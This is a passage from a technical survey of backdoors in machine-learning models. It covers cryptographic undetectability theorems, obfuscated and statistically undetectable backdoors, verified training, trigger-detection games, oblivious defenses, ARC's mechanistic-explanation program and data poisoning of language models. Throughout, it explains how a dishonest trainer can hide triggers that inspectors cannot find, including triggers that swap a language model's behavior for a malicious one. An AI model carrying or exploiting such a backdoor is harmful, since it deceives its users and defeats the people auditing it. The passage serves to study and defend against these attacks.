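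The black-box proof is similar. To detect the change, an inspector who can only query the model has to find an input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. Finding one without the key would break a cryptographic scheme.

Like the other hardness results, these are asymptotic, so they don't settle how well hidden a backdoor is in a network of a particular size.

### The 2022 theorems

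The black-box theorem covers every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. The same assumption refutes the literal reading of Hassabis's conjecture.

In this theorem, no fast algorithm without the key can find any input on which the altered model differs from the original, even given the altered model's weights. The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that seeing examples of triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. But an inspector with the weights may still be able to tell that someone has altered the model, and could then reject it without knowing the triggers.

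The white-box theorems are much narrower. They cover networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed, so that training sets only the output weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for two types:

- **Cosine networks**, from a method called Random Fourier Features. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers. These are the kind of problems that support learning with errors.
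- **ReLU networks**, whose hidden units output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard, meaning that no fast algorithm can detect a slight extra spread in the data along a direction that involves only a few of the variables. Researchers base this on the hardness of the planted clique problem, which is to detect a group of mutual acquaintances that someone has added to a random social network.

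For cosine networks, the key holder can flip the classification of any input that isn't extremely close to the decision boundary. The key holder needs to change only about $d^{\varepsilon}$ of the $d$ input numbers, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. With a million input numbers and $\varepsilon = 1/3$, that is about 100. However, the lattice problem that protects the backdoor then also has only about 100 dimensions, so for a given input size, making the trigger subtler weakens the protection.

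Some existing detectors look for unusual directions in a model's internal statistics. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that these would fail on the cosine network unless they solved the lattice problem. Earlier researchers had proved that statistical query algorithms need superpolynomial resources for closely related problems, which gives this claim some support that doesn't rely on cryptography.

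These white-box backdoors are replicable, meaning that anyone who sees one trigger next to the original input can make others. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the construction as a proof of concept. Most networks go through further training after their random start, and they left open whether a white-box backdoor could survive it.

### Obfuscated models

A 2024 theorem extends white-box undetectability to networks of any architecture, but only if the honest models are obfuscated. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. The theorem uses indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no fast algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart noticeably better than guessing. For example, one program might compute $(x+1)^2$ and another $x^2+2x+1$, with padding to make them equally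 long. After obfuscation, nobody could efficiently work out which formula the programmer had used.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) considers developers who train a network by any method and then obfuscate it. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, a dishonest developer can add a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Obfuscation alone doesn't guarantee this, because the altered and honest models give different outputs on triggers and so aren't equivalent programs. The proof closes this gap by assuming that one-way functions exist.

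Kalavasis and colleagues also prove a version for language models, where a trigger makes the model behave like a different, malicious one. This version additionally assumes that someone can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking prompt. It guarantees white-box undetectability, but they left non-replicability for language models to future work.

This theorem probably matters little to an inspector who has ordinary weights. If honest models weren't obfuscated, the inspector could win the game just by checking for obfuscation. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to obfuscate their models, such as to protect trade secrets and private training data. But they also say that obfuscation reduces white-box access to roughly black-box access, so in practice their theorem is closer to the 2022 black-box result than it first appears. A client could also refuse to accept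 obfuscated models. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too inefficient for real networks.

### Models that are almost identical

The theorems so far limit only fast inspectors. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result that also limits inspectors with unlimited computing power. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

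- The first layer multiplies $n$ input numbers by a random matrix with normally distributed entries, which compresses them to $m$ numbers. Training never changes this layer.
- The rest of the network is bi-Lipschitz. Small changes in the numbers that enter it can't cause very large changes in the output, and large changes can't have very small effects.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

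Someone with the key can take any input and find a different one that the network maps to almost the same output. A system that recognizes images by comparing these outputs could then mistake one image for another. If the usual lattice problems are hard, no fast algorithm without the key can find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The key holder's advantage in closeness grows roughly like $2^{n/m}$, though each additional layer can reduce it.

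Undetectability itself requires no hardness assumption. The total variation distance between two random processes is the largest advantage any inspector could have in telling their outputs apart, however long it computes. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that for honest and altered networks that compress $n$ inputs to $m$ numbers, this distance is at most $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. If a network compresses a million pixels to 1,000 numbers, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.03. Ignoring those factors, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could tell whether a network was honest or altered at most 52% of the time if both were equally likely, and a proof that P = NP wouldn't change this.

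This is possible because honestly trained networks of this type also contain pairs of inputs with almost identical outputs. The tampering barely changes the network, but it gives the trainer a way to find such pairs. An inspector with unlimited time could find them by exhaustive search, but the same search would succeed on an honestly trained network. An honest trainer could also use the key to prove that they trained the model.

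This guarantee is weaker than those of 2022 in that $\sqrt{m/n}$ isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, although it shrinks as the compression increases. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple, fast test achieves an advantage of about this size. An inspector who received many thousands of independently altered networks could therefore combine the weak evidence from each and detect the tampering. If the advantage were negligible, no practical number of networks would be enough.

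The guarantee is also weak for small networks. In Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration, the first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57. If we again ignore the other factors, a bound of that size would allow an inspector to win up to 79% of games. They leave the exact distance for particular network sizes to future work.

Many common networks don't meet the conditions. An image classifier that outputs ten scores usually has to compress its data again after the first layer, which breaks the bi-Lipschitz condition. Developers normally train a language model's first layer, which breaks the condition that it stays fixed.

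### How far this is from a hidden plan

All of these theorems involve a trainer who deliberately tampers with the model and keeps a key. They don't show that ordinary training ever produces undetectable behavior, a question that a later section discusses. They also assume that the attacker controls the training process or the finished model. An attacker who can only add training data is in a weaker position, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) and another later section cover that case.

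The white-box theorems also require the honest training procedure to be suitably random. If it always produced the same weights, an inspector could rerun it and compare the two files. The randomness comes from the first layer in the 2022 and 2026 theorems, and from the obfuscator in the 2024 theorem. Kalavasis and colleagues think white-box undetectable backdoors are unlikely to exist for every training procedure.

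The hidden behavior is mostly modest. In the 2022 theorems, the key holder can change a classifier's output. In the 2026 theorem, the key holder can find pairs of inputs that the network barely distinguishes, but can't choose the output. For the 2022 cosine networks, Bogdanov and colleagues note that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key holder's, so the key gives its owner no real extra power there, although the backdoor is undetectable. Only the 2024 result for language models lets a trigger replace the model's behavior entirely.

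A hidden plan would differ from a backdoor that needs a trigger. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish such backdoors from "secret loyalties", where a model works toward an attacker's goals in many situations without a trigger. The undetectability theorems rely on ordinary inputs almost never revealing the hidden behavior. A model that often acted on a secret loyalty would leave evidence in its ordinary outputs, though inspectors might not recognize it.

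### Certifying a finished model

Suppose a fast checker examines finished models and passes 95% of honest ones. If the training procedure has a white-box undetectable backdoor, the checker must also pass almost exactly 95% of altered models, because otherwise its pass rates would distinguish altered models from honest ones. A checker that never passes an altered model must therefore reject nearly every honest one, so its certificate would be useless.

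Goldwasser and colleagues apply this reasoning to adversarial robustness, the property that small changes to an input don't change a model's answer. Even if a training procedure always produced robust models, a dishonest trainer could deliver a model in which every input has a nearby trigger, and no fast black-box test could distinguish it from a robust one. For the networks covered by the white-box theorems, examining the weights wouldn't help either.

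These theorems leave open whether carefully examining the weights could be enough to detect hidden behavior in other architectures. The range of affected models may be growing, since Bogdanov and colleagues cite another 2026 undetectability result for pre-trained image classifiers, based on sparse principal component analysis.

If inspecting the finished model isn't enough, the client can try to verify the training. Cryptographic methods let a trainer prove that it ran a particular algorithm on particular data. But in the 2022 white-box theorems and the 2026 theorem, the dishonest trainer runs the right algorithm on the right data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. A client who didn't check those numbers could receive a valid proof along with a backdoored model.

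Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Each would prevent the tampering in the 2022 white-box theorems and should also prevent it in the 2026 theorem.

Full cryptographic proofs of training require a lot of computation. Liu and Sharma (2026) report in *Training Witnesses* that one such method can take almost a second per training update for a model with only 10 million parameters. Their own method requires much less computation: the trainer keeps a tamper-evident record of every step, and the system replays a random selection of steps to check them. On a model with about 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19%.

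Random replay is good at catching sustained cheating. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, a trainer who cheats on 500 steps escapes detection with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, but one who cheats on a single step escapes 99% of the time. For their fast implementation, Liu and Sharma also assume that the trainer can't forge or modify the software that signs the record.

The verifier has access to the model's complete starting state, including its initial weights. This access isn't enough to protect against the white-box backdoors if the trainer chose those weights, because the altered random numbers look just like unaltered ones. The verifier would have to generate the numbers itself or check how the trainer generated them.

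*PoTS* (2025) proposes that an auditor repeat individual training steps and compare the resulting weights with the trainer's. The auditor raises an alarm if the difference is larger than the normal variation between training runs. This exposes large deviations, but a trainer could still hide changes within the normal variation.

Verified training works best when the client already knows which procedure to run and is only buying computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the client is also paying for expertise, because the trainer then chooses the procedure. AI companies design their own training procedures, so an outside verifier could confirm that a company followed its declared procedure but would still have to judge whether that procedure was safe.

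## Catching or removing a backdoor without finding it first

The undetectability theorems concern an inspector who must decide whether someone altered a model, without being given any particular input. A defender may not need to know that. A bank could instead check whether each loan application is a trigger as it arrives. Or it could replace the model's direct answer with one recomputed in a way the attacker can't control. Either approach can work against some backdoors that no fast inspection would reveal.

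### A game about one input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe the task of recognizing a trigger as a game between an attacker and a detector:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known function class.
2. A referee draws the trigger $x^*$ at random from $D$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. The two functions must disagree on $x^*$, but on a random input from $D$ they may disagree with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
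4. The referee flips a coin. The detector gets either $f$ and a fresh random input, or $f^*$ and $x^*$.

The detector receives a complete description of only one of the two functions, which it can run on any number of random inputs. It then accepts or rejects the input being tested. The attacker knows the detector's method in advance, so the detector's confidence is its probability of winning against the strongest possible attacker.

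The random trigger gives the detector a chance. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, and every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on the rest. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing $x^*$, it could pick an original that outputs 1 on $x^*$ and a backdoored function that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whichever way the coin landed, the detector would get a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated input, so it could only guess.

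In the actual game, the attacker must choose the original function before the referee draws the trigger, so the trigger almost certainly lands on an input where the original outputs 0. The backdoored function must then output 1 on that input, and the detector can win by rejecting any input that produces a 1.

This rule makes the game less realistic. An attacker who wants one particular loan approved will choose the trigger, and the guarantees don't cover that case.

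### Relearning the function and taking a vote

If the detector has unlimited computing time, its best confidence depends almost entirely on the VC dimension $d$ of the class:

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right).$$

The $\Theta$ omits a constant factor, which is between about 1/2 and 15 according to Christiano and colleagues' proof. For a class of VC dimension 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one input in a million, the best confidence a detector can reach is between 98.5% and 99.95%. If the backdoor may change one input in a hundred, no detector can do better than a coin flip.

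In this result, the attacker picks 1,000 inputs that the class can label in every possible way, makes them the only inputs, each equally likely, and labels each one by a coin flip. The backdoor reverses the label of one input, the trigger, which is 0.1% of the total. A reversed coin flip is as random as the original, so the detector can only guess whether there is a backdoor.

An attacker limited to one input in a million can give 999 of these inputs a probability of one in a million each, and the last one the rest. The trigger then lands among the 999 only about 0.1% of the time. The detector has to guess in those cases and wins in all others, so it wins 99.95% of the time.

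The detector relearns the function from small samples. It draws some random inputs, labels them with the function it was given, and uses this sample to predict the output on the suspicious input. It repeats this many times with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual output.

The samples need to be small enough that most contain no changed inputs. When the backdoor changes one input in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000. At least 80% of these contain no changed input, so their labels are exactly those the original function would give. A sample of ten million would give more accurate predictions on a function without a backdoor, but it could contain about ten changed inputs, and relearning might reproduce the backdoor.

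For VC dimension 1,000 and 200,000 examples, a prediction method by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. Voting limits the effect of samples that contain changed inputs, since with 2,000 votes the chance that a quarter or more of the samples contain one is below 0.005%. The detector then wrongly rejects at most about 1% of honest inputs and misses at most about 2% of triggers. These error rates average 1.5%, which gives the lower figure of 98.5%.

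This works because a backdoored function must be unusual in its class if the backdoor changes its output on far fewer than one input in $d$. Relearning replaces it with a more typical function. Christiano and colleagues show that the detector can get nearly the same guarantee by picking a random function close to the one it was given and comparing the two functions' outputs on the suspicious input. This takes one draw instead of many rounds of learning. For a neural network, they suggest approximating the draw by making small random changes to the weights.

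### When the detector has to be fast

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's method takes exponential time in general. A class is efficiently defendable, or defendable for short, if there is a fixed polynomial $p$ such that a polynomial-time detector can reach any confidence $1-\delta$ whenever $\varepsilon < 1/p(n, 1/\delta)$. Without this limit on $\varepsilon$, even a detector with unlimited time would fail.

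Every efficiently PAC learnable class is defendable. The detector runs the same vote but makes each prediction with the fast learning algorithm. For 99% confidence, the proof sets the learner's error and failure probability to one in 1,200 and uses about 920 votes. Single halfspaces are defendable because a fast algorithm learns them.

The converse fails, because a learner sees only examples, while a detector also has the function's description. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of $2^n$ functions with independent random outputs. No fast algorithm can learn these functions from examples. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot choose a backdoored function close to the original, and a detector that accepts everything wins.

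That is a rather trivial win for the detector, so the paper also gives a version in which the attacker always has a valid move. The new class contains every function from the old one, plus copies of those functions with the answer changed at one input. The detector reads the function's description and checks whether the suspicious input is the one with the changed answer.

A technical weakness of both examples is that their random answers have to come from a shared source outside the program or from an exponentially long table. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace them if one-way functions exist, but haven't proved this.

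### Checking the depth of a decision tree

Decision trees are a more natural case where defense is faster than learning. If all inputs are equally likely, the detector only has to run the tree once on the input being tested and count how many different variables the tree checks. An unusually high count makes the input suspicious.

Suppose an input reaches a leaf after $k$ different variables. A random input reaches the same leaf with probability $2^{-k}$. Now let the trigger reach depth $k$ in the original tree and depth $k^*$ in the backdoored one. Every input that matches the trigger on all of those variables reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on all of these inputs. This gives

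$$2^{-(k+k^*)} \le \varepsilon.$$

If the backdoor changes the output on very few inputs, the trigger must be deep in at least one of the trees. It is unlikely to be deep in the original, because the attacker chose that tree before the referee drew the trigger.

For example, a tree might have 1,000 leaves and the detector a target of 99% confidence. The leaves that a random input reaches with probability at most 1/100,000 each account for at most 1% of inputs together. So with probability at least 99%, the trigger lands at depth 16 or less in the original tree. If the backdoor changes fewer than one input in ten billion, the inequality implies that the trigger lands at depth 17 or more in the backdoored tree. The detector therefore rejects any input for which the tree checks at least 17 variables.

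Christiano and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm that learns decision trees from uniformly random examples. Such an algorithm does exist for a learner that can choose its own inputs, and a detector that has the tree can compute the outputs for those inputs itself, so the voting defense would also work. But it would need to evaluate the tree many times, while the depth check evaluates it only once. Christiano and colleagues call a defense like the depth check "mechanistic" because it uses how the function arrives at its answer.

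### Circuits that hide the trigger

Polynomial-size Boolean circuits, the most general class of fast functions, cannot be defended if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, which Kalavasis and colleagues also assumed for obfuscated networks. Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time detector does noticeably better than guessing, even if the backdoor changes only one of the $2^n$ inputs.

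In the proof, the original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with key $K$. Once the attacker sees the trigger, it "punctures" the key there. The punctured key can be used to compute the right answer on every other input but reveals nothing about the answer on the trigger. The backdoored function is an obfuscated program that uses the punctured key, with the wrong answer for the trigger hard-coded.

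A third program shows why the detector fails. It uses the punctured key but has the right answer written in. It behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored program only in the written-in answer, and nobody with just the punctured key can tell the right answer from the wrong one. A fast detector therefore can't distinguish the original from the backdoored program either.

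Detection is hard only because the detector's computing time is limited. Circuits with polynomial-length descriptions have polynomial VC dimension, so a detector with unlimited time would almost always succeed when the backdoor changes the function's output on one input in $2^n$. A fast detector would also succeed if it had the original key, because it could compute the right answer and compare it with the function's output. The attacker also needs full control of the finished function. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* points out that the training procedure has to learn any backdoor that comes only from added data.

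It is an open question whether shallow circuits are defendable. These circuits have polynomial size and logarithmic depth, so they are equivalent to polynomial-size Boolean formulas. Kearns and Valiant's cryptographic results show that they are hard to learn. If they are shown to be defendable, they would be the first natural class known to be defendable but not efficiently learnable.

An example by Thomas Read shows why a simple mechanistic check might not be enough for formulas. Suppose a formula outputs 1 when the last two bits of its input are both 1, and a backdoor makes it also output 1 on the input 11…10. The obvious way to write the backdoored formula includes a part that checks whether every bit except the last is 1. That part almost never outputs 1 on random inputs, so a detector could flag any input that activates it. But Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives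 every combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time on random inputs, so the trigger doesn't give any single gate an unusual combination. A detector would first have to rewrite the formula into a more revealing form, and nobody has a general method for that.

### Recomputing the answer

A defender who knows something about the correct answers can sometimes remove a backdoor without deciding whether any input is a trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any. The paper's method builds on 1980s work on correcting unreliable programs.

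Suppose the correct rule is $f(x) = 7x \bmod 101$, and a model follows it everywhere except at $x = 20$, where an attacker has changed the answer. Because the rule is linear, every number $r$ satisfies

$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r) \pmod{101}.$$

To find the answer at 20, we pick $r$ at random, say 55, and query the model at $20 + 55 = 75$ and at 55. It returns 20 and 82. The difference is $-62$, which equals 39 modulo 101. This matches the direct calculation, because $7 \times 20 = 140$ also equals 39 modulo 101.

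The attacker knows we care about 20 but can't predict which two numbers we will ask about, because each is uniformly random on its own. An attempt uses the corrupted answer only when $r = 0$ or $r = 20$, so it fails about 2% of the time. If we make 15 attempts and take the majority answer, the chance of an error is below one in six billion.

This simple version fails when the inputs are lists of real numbers from a bounded region. The point $x + r$ may lie outside the region, and its distribution depends on $x$, so the attacker may be able to corrupt the model's answers where the point tends to land. Goldwasser and colleagues choose two random points on a line through $x$ so that each point by itself is uniformly distributed over the region. They then extend the straight line through the model's two answers back to $x$. To guard against corrupted answers, they repeat this and take the median.

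Extending the line magnifies small errors. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its boundary, so the two points tend to be far from $x$ and close to each other. If they lie 98% and 99% of the way from $x$ to the boundary and the model's answers are off by up to 0.001, the recomputed answer can be off by about 0.2. To guarantee answers within $\delta$ for inputs with $n$ coordinates, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. The attacker can still choose where the recomputed answer falls within the margin of $\delta$. But the number of queries doesn't depend on $n$ and the defender needs no labeled data, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to $n$.

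If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version that uses some labeled data magnifies errors less and removes any systematic bias.

The method extends to polynomials of degree $k$. The defender then needs $k+1$ points on the line, and errors can grow by a factor of about $(nk^2)^k$ for $n$ coordinates. With $n=100$ and $k=2$, this factor is about 160,000, ignoring constants, so the guarantee is useful only for low degrees and very accurate models.

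When the inputs are bits, Goldwasser and colleagues show how a defender can replace the whole model. They assume that the correct rule is close to a weighted sum of parity functions in which every nonzero weight is fairly large. An accurate model must then give substantial weight to the same parities, whatever else the attacker has done. A known algorithm finds these parities by querying the model. The defender re-estimates their weights from honest labeled examples and builds a clean model from the result.

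The method covers juntas and shallow decision trees. For rules that depend on about $\log n$ variables, it takes polynomial time if the model is wrong on at most about one input in $n^2$. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn these rules from random examples alone. So a model that may have a backdoor can still help with the hard part of learning, which is finding which variables matter.

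Unlike in Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker here may choose which input to corrupt but not the correct rule or the distribution of inputs. The defender needs only black-box access, so obfuscating the model doesn't help the attacker.

The guarantee is also different. The defender's answer will be almost the same as that of some clean model the attacker had no influence over, but that model can still be wrong about a particular input.

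The main limitation is that the defender must know the form of the correct rule. For photographs, nobody has a formula that connects the correct label of one image to those of random other images. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method of this kind works for every distribution of data. A common defense for image models, randomized smoothing, averages the model's answers on slightly altered copies of the input. This helps against ordinary adversarial examples, but an attacker who controls the model can corrupt its answers on all inputs near a chosen one without noticeably reducing its accuracy.

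### Explaining behavior from the weights

Checking a decision tree's depth works because the tree's structure shows how it reaches an answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did their work, hopes to do something similar for neural networks. It wants explanations that an algorithm can use to predict a network's behavior, even if they are as long as the network and no person could follow them.

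The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates what makes such a prediction mechanistic. Suppose a program outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs of $n$ bits. Sampling suggests that it outputs 1 on nearly all inputs. A mechanistic estimator that starts from an estimate of 0 and has no explanation for the pattern would put the average output at $100/2^n$, because it counts only the inputs it has checked. This estimate seems perverse for an ordinary program, but less so for a backdoored model, whose behavior on unseen inputs differs from what the seen ones suggest.

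An explanation can also reveal risks too small to find by sampling. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is $10^{-18}$, and measuring it by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in all.

All this assumes that surprising behavior has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle, that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose gates can each run backward.

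Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits. It has property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros gives an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, which receives a circuit $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, such that:

- for every $C$ with property $P$, there is a $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ for which $V(C,\pi) = 1$;
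- for 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, there is no such $\pi$.

Property $P$ would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of producing an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. The probability that none of them do is about $e^{-2^n}$, which is roughly one in $10^{445}$ for $n = 10$. But some circuits have the property for a clear reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and the advice string could contain this explanation.

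ARC first considered a simpler property, that a circuit always outputs 1. But a verifier could test this property quite well on a few random inputs without any advice, and many random circuits are constant. For property $P$, finding even one counterexample by random testing may be infeasible.

Without the 1% allowance, the verifier could never accept a circuit that lacks the property, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean that whenever "yes" answers have short proofs, "no" answers do too, which most complexity theorists doubt. With the allowance, the advice only has to be good evidence that a circuit has the property. For example, a circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%, so the verifier may have to accept circuits of this type even when they lack it.

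The conjecture is that an explanation exists, which doesn't imply that anyone can find it. It is therefore compatible with obfuscation, because the advice for a circuit with a hidden design could include the secret key.

### What would refute the conjecture

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every polynomial-time verifier either rejects all short advice for some circuit with property $P$ or accepts some advice for more than 1% of random circuits. An unconditional refutation would be very hard to find, because it would almost certainly also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. A refutation based on a cryptographic assumption seems more realistic.

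The conjecture could also fail for the less interesting reason that property $P$ isn't rare among random circuits. ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that $P$ would then no longer count as an outrageous coincidence and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture, though he thinks this very unlikely. A clever test based on sampling might instead make the conjecture true without explaining anything, and ARC would then want to revise it. ARC also suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out any circuit having $P$ by pure chance.

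The Alignment Research Center says that a real refutation of the computational no-coincidence conjecture might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) similarly concludes that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

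Theoretical work has extended the conjecture without settling it. A March 2025 post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, proves that under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. Dunbar and Aaronson moved it closer to AI by looking for random neural networks that behave like random functions. They found that the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent in deep, very wide networks exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The tanh function meets this condition. With the common ReLU function, outputs become more alike with each layer unless one subtracts about 0.4 from the function. For the networks that qualify, they propose a new coincidence to explain, which is that no input in a given set makes every output negative.

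### Progress on estimation

Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on a more practical goal, the matching sampling principle. For any type of network, a mechanistic estimator with a suitable explanation should predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The explanation must not be much longer than the network's weights. The estimator also has to handle many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

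ARC reached this goal for one simple case in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out approximate averages, variances and higher-order correlations for each layer in turn, without running the network.

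For a fixed number of layers, the method's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also estimated, with errors under 30%, some probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with similar computation. It often took longer to run than sampling because ARC hadn't optimized the code for its hardware.

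The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes similar methods for several other random problems. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

None of these networks has learned anything, so they don't contain the structure that an explanation would have to capture. Training can create specific high-order correlations that the current algorithm doesn't account for. ARC hopes to handle them by updating the explanation after every training step. If the updates take as much computing as the training, they would double the total computing needed.

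The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) also proposes watching the training, recording each piece of structure as training adds it, because analyzing the finished weights could be hopeless if someone has obfuscated them. This resembles giving the detector the original key in the circuit game. It requires access to the whole training run, which a bank that buys a finished model doesn't have.

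According to the same overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of turning structure into useful advice, and the author writes that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The part of the program closest to catching triggers is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an input when the model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. Nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while working on explaining why trained models perform well at all.

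## Backdoors that enter a model through its training data

The attackers discussed so far could choose the finished function, edit the weights or pick the random numbers used in training. Many real attackers can do less. Developers train language models on text from the public internet, so someone can publish examples that pair a trigger with a bad response and wait for a developer to collect them. Security researchers call this data poisoning.

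The simplest poisoned models respond to one fixed phrase, and blocking the phrase stops the attack. But a trigger can also be a rule that many inputs satisfy, such as a style of writing, so the attacker can make a new trigger for every one the defender blocks. In the worst case, the rule would work like a cipher, and no defender could work out what the triggers had in common. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Masahiro Kaneko proved that an attacker who controls only the labels in the training data can't install a cipher-like rule.

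### Installing a rule means learning it

Kaneko calls the rule a verifier, a function $V$ that outputs 1 for triggers and 0 for all other inputs. Training has installed $V$ with error rates $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$ if, on inputs from a distribution $D$, the model gives the normal response to at most a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and the bad response to at most a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. Both rates matter because a model that always gives the bad response makes no errors on triggers but hasn't learned $V$.

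A training procedure is poisoning-based if it depends on $V$ only through the labels in its training set $S$, which consists of $m$ inputs $x$ drawn independently from $D$, each with its label $V(x)$. For a language model, the label determines whether the example shows the bad response or a normal one. The architecture, initial weights and random numbers, for example, may not depend on $V$. The attacker may still choose $D$ with the rule in mind and may run the training.

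Let $B$ be a fast test for whether a model gives the bad response to an input. The main lemma is that if a polynomial-time procedure $\mathrm{Train}$ installs $V$, then

$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x)$$

is an efficient learner for $V$. In words, the learner trains a backdoored model on its examples and predicts "trigger" whenever that model gives the bad response.

The proof takes three steps. The learner needs only labeled examples, because nothing else in the training depends on $V$. It is fast because $\mathrm{Train}$ and $B$ are fast. And it is wrong exactly when the backdoor misses a trigger or goes off by mistake, so

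$$\Pr[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] \le \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0].$$

Suppose the backdoor fails to activate on 5% of triggers and activates on 1% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers. The learned rule then errs on $0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.5$, or 3% of inputs.

If only one input in a thousand is a trigger, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 1%, but a rule that never predicts "trigger" would err on only 0.1% of inputs. For rare triggers, the two separate rates are more informative. The learned rule still catches 95% of triggers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

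It follows that poisoning can't install a rule that no fast algorithm can learn. If an attacker could install a pseudorandom function this way, the training procedure would break the cryptography behind that function. A defender can therefore also reconstruct any rule that poisoning does install, by rerunning the attacker's training procedure on as many labeled examples as the attacker used. Kaneko assumes that this procedure is public, as cryptographers usually do, and that only $V$ is secret.

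A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the model's input, a defender who can see the whole input will see the key too. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the lemma applies. Kaneko extends the argument to any training data that a fast program can compute from labeled examples, such as poisoned comparisons that an attacker might add to a reward model's training set.

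Reconstruction adds little for a defender who can already recognize the bad response, because that defender can identify triggers with the same error rates by running the suspect model on an input and checking the output. Reconstruction helps more when the bad response is hard to spot, as with subtly insecure code, or when the defender wants to screen inputs before they reach the model. The other half of the result, that an attacker cannot install hard rules, is stronger because it holds regardless of what the defender has or knows.

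### Testing the argument on language models

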